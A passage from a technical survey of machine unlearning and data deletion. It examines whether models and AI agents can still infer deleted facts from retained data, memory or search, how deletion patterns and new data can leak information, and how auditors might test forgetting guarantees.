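The coin task supports the view that a guarantee should limit what observers can learn, because many flips together give strong evidence about the bias even though no number of them implies it. The city task also fits the view that anything that implies a forgotten fact must be removed, since accurate distances would determine the answer.

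Every document in both tasks was about the hidden facts, whereas ordinary training data would contain only a few clues among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because the inferences there would be much more complex. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) finds that models are limited in a related ability, combining facts from training into new knowledge.

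### Whether better reasoning recovers more

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at predicting the training data, so the gain seems to come from drawing the conclusion rather than learning the examples. The researchers caution that OpenAI may have fine-tuned the two models differently.

Later work found related abilities without repeating the comparison. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to always pick the riskier of two options, and some of these models could then describe themselves as risk-taking. No study seems to have repeated the city or coin tasks on a model from 2026, or measured how much more a current reasoning model recovers from retained data, so the best-known figures come from models that are several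 generations old.

Model size alone has had mixed effects. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, retrained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters could complete about the same share of deleted passages, but larger models more often reconstructed a text from damaged versions. In the deep-unlearning benchmark, most methods worked better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suspect that a larger model better represents how facts are connected, so that removing one weakens the others. If they are right, this could make a fact easier for the model to infer as well as easier for a developer to remove.

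A deleted fact can be recovered only if the model has kept the clues and someone combines them. Better reasoning helps with the combining. Wei and colleagues found that when their judge gave higher scores than the students did, the model had often supplied 50 to 100 supporting facts, too many for people to trace every path. The judge also sometimes missed a step that the students saw, which a stronger judge might catch. Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models write out reasoning before answering, although current models routinely do so. Some inferences, however, need very little reasoning, such as naming a patient's illness from the fact that she takes levodopa.

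But a model cannot infer her illness from her prescription if it does not remember the prescription. Her prescription may be a single line among millions, whereas the researchers used thousands of statements for each hidden city, although they did not look for the smallest number that would work. Larger models remember more. On the same data, Liu and colleagues found 76,648 memorised passages for their smallest model and 175,813 for their largest. Both trends suggest that recovery from R will become more common as models improve, but nobody has measured how quickly.

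### Ordinary generalisation or failed unlearning

One defence of the retraining standard is that models are meant to draw inferences from R. On this view, a model that reproduces a deleted passage because it can count in Roman numerals has not failed to forget it. Liu and colleagues describe the passages that survive deletion as "largely benign and rare", and found none that a model had produced by anything more creative than following a pattern or reconstructing a near-duplicate. Removing a model's ability to draw conclusions from distances would make it worse at geography without making it forget anything more about City 50337.

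Some unlearning methods can push a model below what R supports. In Yang and Yeung's tests, gradient ascent and NPO made the forgotten facts far less likely than they were for a model never trained on them. At a similar level of forgetting, these methods also ended up about twice as far from the retrained reference as gentler methods did. A developer who uses them to suppress every possible inference may therefore get a worse model that is also visibly different from one never trained on F.

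This defence correctly describes what retraining promises, but it would not reassure everyone. Instead of Paris, the forgotten fact could be the address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and instead of distances, the retained data could be remarks about how long it takes her to reach various shops and stations. She would care whether the model can produce the address, not whether it generalised correctly.

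The experiments cannot show whether a case like hers is very rare, and so easier to dismiss, because none started from a sample of real deletion requests. Wu and colleagues chose a family network because its facts imply one another. Wei and colleagues took facts from a densely linked database, Liu and colleagues took passages that a model had already memorised, and Treutlein and colleagues wrote thousands of clues for every secret. Each choice makes recovery more likely than for a typical request. But the models were small or old, which probably makes recovery less likely.

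Estimating how often retained facts restore a forgotten one would need a random sample of deletion requests and three models to compare: one trained on all the data, one trained without the deleted records, and one trained without the deleted records or the retained facts that reveal them. The third model is the hardest to build because someone must first find those facts.

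## Whether the dependencies can be known and cut safely

A company that promises more than retraining has to find the retained facts that reveal the deleted one. Deep unlearning and P2E2 start from a dependency model Σ, the list of rules that connect other data with the deleted value. A limit on belief requires similar knowledge of how the data arose. Even a careful company may leave rules off the list. Deletions based on a correct list can also reveal the value, or stop working as new data arrive.

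### Rules missing from the list

Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish the rules a company has listed, Σ, from Σ*, an idealised set that contains every real dependency in the data. Let V be the data that remain visible after a deletion and P the deletion pattern. They propose guarantees of the form

Leak(V, P; Σ*) ≤ Leak(V, P; Σ) + Slack(V, P; Σ* \ Σ)

The first term on the right is how far an observer's belief can shift through the rules in Σ, and the company can lower it by deleting more. The slack term covers whatever the rules missing from Σ add. A company that certifies only the first term claims only that observers stay within the limit if they reason solely with the rules in Σ.

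The proposed inequality is unproven, and it holds only if the slack includes routes that combine missing rules with listed ones. In a variant of the salary table, each manager supervises people at only one level, but the company doesn't know this. It has listed the rule that level determines pay band, so it deletes e5's level along with the band. An observer who knows both rules can still infer the level from the manager, and then the band from the level, with certainty. The missing rule alone reveals only the level, so a slack term computed from it alone would be zero even though the band can be recovered.

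Chakraborty and colleagues mention that the slack could be bounded by assumptions about how much Σ covers or by statistical confidence in rules that software has mined from the data. Without either, the company should report the slack as a remaining risk.

An assumption about coverage has to limit the number of missing clues as well as their strength. Even if no missing clue can shift the odds by more than 10 per cent, fifty independent clues that all point the same way can multiply the odds by about 117. Fifty clues would almost never all point the same way, and a typical set would move the odds towards the truth by a factor of only about 1.2. Yes/no rules cannot express either figure, because they treat each clue as either harmless or conclusive. Weighted rules could, but someone would still have to find out which clues are copies of one another.

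Statistical confidence is easier to obtain but covers less. If 300 randomly chosen records contain no exception to a rule, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the rule fails in at most 1 per cent of cases. This helps only with rules that somebody thought to test, and a table with 30 columns besides the salary band has 4,525 combinations of one, two or three columns that might predict the band. Even a search through all of them would miss a pay scale that a trade union publishes on its website.

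*Towards Inference-Aware Privacy Guidance for Data Preparation* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require a list of dependencies. The curator finds the records that match what a release shows about a person and measures how common the secret is among them. In the paper's example, nearly all patients who take ART, a treatment for HIV, have an HIV diagnosis in the data. Releasing the fact that someone takes ART therefore raises the measured support for HIV, even if nobody wrote down the connection. The curator repeats the measurement after each step of preparing the data, and every intermediate version has to stay within a fixed budget.

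The same measurement would find the link between levodopa and Parkinson's in the hospital's files. But it can find only patterns that the files contain, and for a patient with an unusual combination of treatments, it may be based on two or three records. This method reduces the slack but gives no upper limit for it.

### Deletions that give the value away

Even if Σ is complete, the way a company uses it can reveal the deleted value. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, an employee's team and title predict the salary band only for bands B3 and above. When asked to delete a band in that range, the company also deletes the team and title so that they can't be used to infer it. An observer who sees those two cells empty can infer that the deleted band is probably B3 or higher.

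Some invented numbers show how strong this clue can be. With six equally likely bands, the observer starts at odds of 2 to 1 in favour of B3 or higher. The company always deletes team and title when someone in B3 or higher makes a request, and deletes them for unrelated reasons in one out of ten requests from people in B1 and B2. Empty cells are therefore ten times as likely for a high band as for a low one, which raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. If the cells are still there, the band must be B1 or B2. The policy therefore reveals more about lower-paid employees, whose bands the rule could not have predicted.

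This happens because the company tries to delete no more than it needs to. The rule applies only to some bands, so if the company blocks it only where it applies, the choice of cells to delete depends on the hidden band. Leaving team and title in place for everyone would make the pattern uninformative, but the rule would then expose the high bands. The company can prevent both leaks by deleting the two cells in every request instead of 70 per cent of them. Randomising the choice works less well because, to make intact cells less revealing, the company would have to leave them in place for some of the higher-paid employees, whose bands the rule would then expose.

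Storage can leave a pattern too. Garg and colleagues point out that if a server keeps files next to one another, the gap left by a deleted file may show the file's size and perhaps its owner. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* relies on history-independent data structures, which leave no such gap because their layout in memory reveals nothing beyond their current contents, though they do not hide which cells of a table are empty.

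The timing of a deletion is harder to hide. Many databases first mark a row as deleted and reclaim the space later, and this clean-up can appear in logs or briefly change the database's speed. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest handling requests in batches, allowing a window of time instead of an exact deadline, and adding dummy work. They leave open how much of this would be enough.

Trained models have an equivalent problem. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes it as a game in which an adversary receives candidate records, queries the model after a deletion and tries to identify the deleted record. A developer who removes further records to block an inference may give this adversary more deletions to detect.

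### New data after the deletion

A deletion that is safe when the company certifies it can become unsafe as new data are added. The company deletes e5's band and level but keeps the team and title. An observer who counts the three matching rows still puts the odds of B4 at 2 to 1. For someone who started at even odds, this doubles the odds, which is within a limit of a fourfold change. Over the next year, the company hires twenty more people with the same team and title, all in B4. The odds are now 22 to 1, or about 96 per cent, although nobody has added anything about e5. If ten of the new employees had been in B5 instead, the odds would have fallen to 12 to 11.

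New records are only one cause of this drift. A later model may predict the band better from the same columns, or the company may publish a new dashboard that shows average pay by team. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a system keep running summaries of how strongly the data support each inference, with triggers that detect when an old guarantee has failed. Databases already update stored results when the underlying data change, but this keeps the results correct without measuring what they reveal.

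Repairing a failed guarantee can create a new deletion pattern that also reveals what was forgotten. If the company removes e5's title only when the new rows point to the correct band, the removal confirms that band. It should remove the title whenever the rows point strongly to any band. If it has deleted e5's band, it has to do this anyway, because it can no longer check which band is correct.

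### Agents that have already acted on the data

*Forgetting Without Restarting* defines "execution-state unlearning" for AI agents that have already worked a piece of information into their summaries, plans and cache. A session consists of observations o₁ to o_T, such as user messages, tool results and retrieved memories, and each one updates the agent's state:

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

The information to forget, z, first arrives at step τ. The counterfactual session leaves z out of that observation and keeps every other observation word for word. Unlearning is exact if the agent ends in the state that this edited session would have produced.

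The sessions with and without z are identical before step τ, when z arrived, so the system can restore a saved state from just before that step. Everything the model wrote afterwards may depend on z, because z was in its context. The system therefore replays the session from step τ without z, which takes T − τ + 1 steps, where T is the total number of steps. If z arrived at step 15 of 20, the system replays six steps. The proof assumes that the model's randomness is fixed and that the agent has done nothing irreversible since z arrived, such as sending an email.

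In 280 test sessions with Llama 3.1 8B, the agent revealed the target as often after the stored memory record was deleted as it did with no deletion, in 86 to 100 per cent of sessions depending on the test suite. In a separate test, a user withdrew an objection to one of two similar service providers. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32 per cent of the time. An agent that had seen it avoided the provider every time, even after the memory record was deleted, and never mentioned why, so a search for the deleted text would have found nothing. Replay brought the rate back to 32 per cent. In the main tests, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart.

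Replay works less well when a later message was a reaction to the deleted one. Suppose a patient tells her assistant that she has Parkinson's, and it offers to book a neurologist. She replies that Thursday is fine and that she wants to ask the neurologist about her tremor. Later she asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis. The replay removes her first message but keeps her reply, so in the new session she accepts an appointment that nobody offered. The assistant can infer her illness from the reply, yet this still counts as exact unlearning under the definition. *Forgetting Without Restarting* acknowledges this limit and excludes from its guarantee facts correlated with z and human messages that would have been different without z.

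Deletion-as-control permits the same mismatch when Bob reposts Alice's words, on the grounds that Bob acted for himself. That justification is weaker here because the patient wrote both messages. Garg and colleagues would have her delete everything she sent, which solves the problem but loses the whole conversation. A system could also use a language model to predict what she would have written instead, but nobody could check the prediction.

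*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include all later messages derived from the deleted content, which its system finds by recording each message's origins. This can catch a summary that the model wrote after reading the diagnosis. But a system can log only what the model read before writing, not why a person typed a reply.

### Removing what the agent derived

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, try to remove information from both an agent's memory and its model weights. They argue that removing it from only one is not enough, because the model can write a fact left in its weights back into memory, and memory can supply a fact left there to the model. Their method first cleans the memory, then trains the model to be uncertain about the forgotten material.

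The memory step uses a graph in which arrows run from each stored message to the summaries, reflections and other entries the agent derived from it. The dependency closure of a deletion request is everything reachable by following the arrows from the forgotten messages. Under the paper's formula, the system deletes the whole closure, but the implementation counts each shared entry's remaining sources and deletes the entry only when none are left. An entry drawn from three messages therefore survives when one of them is forgotten, and it may still contain the forgotten fact.

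After this step, accuracy in answering the forgotten questions from memory fell from 78 to 14 per cent on one set of medical questions, from 84 to 30 per cent on a second and from 68 to 26 per cent on a third. Accuracy on retained questions changed by at most two percentage points.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test with 35 planted secrets, an attacker who held every file and all current keys recovered all 35 after ordinary deletion and none after deletion with this method. But in an agent whose summaries also draw on earlier summaries, deleting 1 per cent of the conversation turns also erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories, because each memory had so many sources. A memory that draws on 137 turns has only about a one-in-four chance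 of remaining readable when a random 1 per cent of turns are deleted.

Both methods trace what was derived from a record, but not other information that implies its contents. The pharmacy did not derive the patient's prescription from her diagnosis, so no closure of this kind contains the prescription. If a system logs every step, the log can in principle be used to identify everything derived from a record, but no log can be used to identify everything that implies a fact. In practice, even derivation is hard for outsiders to trace. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey based partly on official documentation, finds that deployed assistants let users delete saved memories but disclose little about where derived memories came from.

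### Whether agents regain facts from memory or search

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested agents with access to stored memories and an offline web search. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then made them unlearn ten of those authors. Besides NPO, they tried gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forgotten answers with ordinary training on the rest, and KL minimisation, which instead keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. They scored the agents' answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answers. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 on the forgotten authors and Qwen 43.6.

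| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama, KL minimisation | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

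Memory raised the score on forgotten authors in five of the six cases. Search lowered it in all six, but it also cut the average score on retained authors from 34.9 to 17.3, and Qwen often returned an empty answer, so the lower scores do not show better forgetting. KL minimisation on Qwen had the lowest score with the weights alone and the highest with memory and search together, so testing the model alone can badly mislead a developer about the agent.

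It is less clear that the agents regained facts from memory. Lin and colleagues say in one place that the memory bank and the search store contained no record of the forgotten authors, but elsewhere they describe a search corpus with records for all 200 authors. If the stores had no such records, the agents cannot have looked up the answers. Memories of other authors might still have helped them word their answers more like the expected ones, or brought out knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. An agent trained without the ten authors would help separate these explanations, but the main results do not include one.

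### What an auditor could check

On the narrow view, an auditor needs to compare the released system with one that never received the record. For an agent, she can rerun the logged session without the record. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between an agent that never saw a fact and one that saw it and then deleted the source. Without such a control, a leak is hard to interpret. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that commercial agents still revealed private attributes after users had deleted all their memories, but some of those answers could be good guesses. The rates ranged from 2.2 per cent for Copilot to 18.1 per cent for Replika in one of its two test conditions.

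She should examine the model's probabilities as well as its words. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026), an assistant no longer repeated a deleted code when asked, but its probability scores still helped an attacker confirm a code he already suspected. None of these checks requires a dependency model, and new records from unrelated people do not invalidate their results.

If the company promised to remove whatever implies the fact, the auditor can have software apply the company's list of rules, Σ, to the remaining data until nothing new follows. For P2E2 she also needs to know when each value arrived. This shows exactly what the listed rules imply, but the list may be incomplete. She can look for missing rules by mining the data or asking people who know the field, though finding none doesn't prove that the list is complete.

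A limit on belief allows a more direct test. The auditor picks employees who have not asked for any deletion, applies the company's deletion policy to their salary bands in a copy of the database, and has attackers guess the bands from the remaining data and the pattern of empty cells. She knows the true bands, so the company need not keep deleted data for the audit. If the limit is a factor of four and two bands are equally likely, no attacker should be right more than 80 per cent of the time on average. A higher rate disproves the guarantee, but a lower one might mean only that her attackers were weak, or that the people who ask for deletion differ from those she picked. She would also have to repeat the test as new data arrive.

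Chakraborty and colleagues propose that each part of a system issue its own certificate that gives the date it physically removed the data and a leakage limit for a named dependency model and set of outputs. The auditor could then see which rules the company had considered. Nobody has yet worked out how to combine such certificates. If a database and a dashboard can each shift an observer's odds by at most a factor of four, using both could still shift them by a factor of sixteen.
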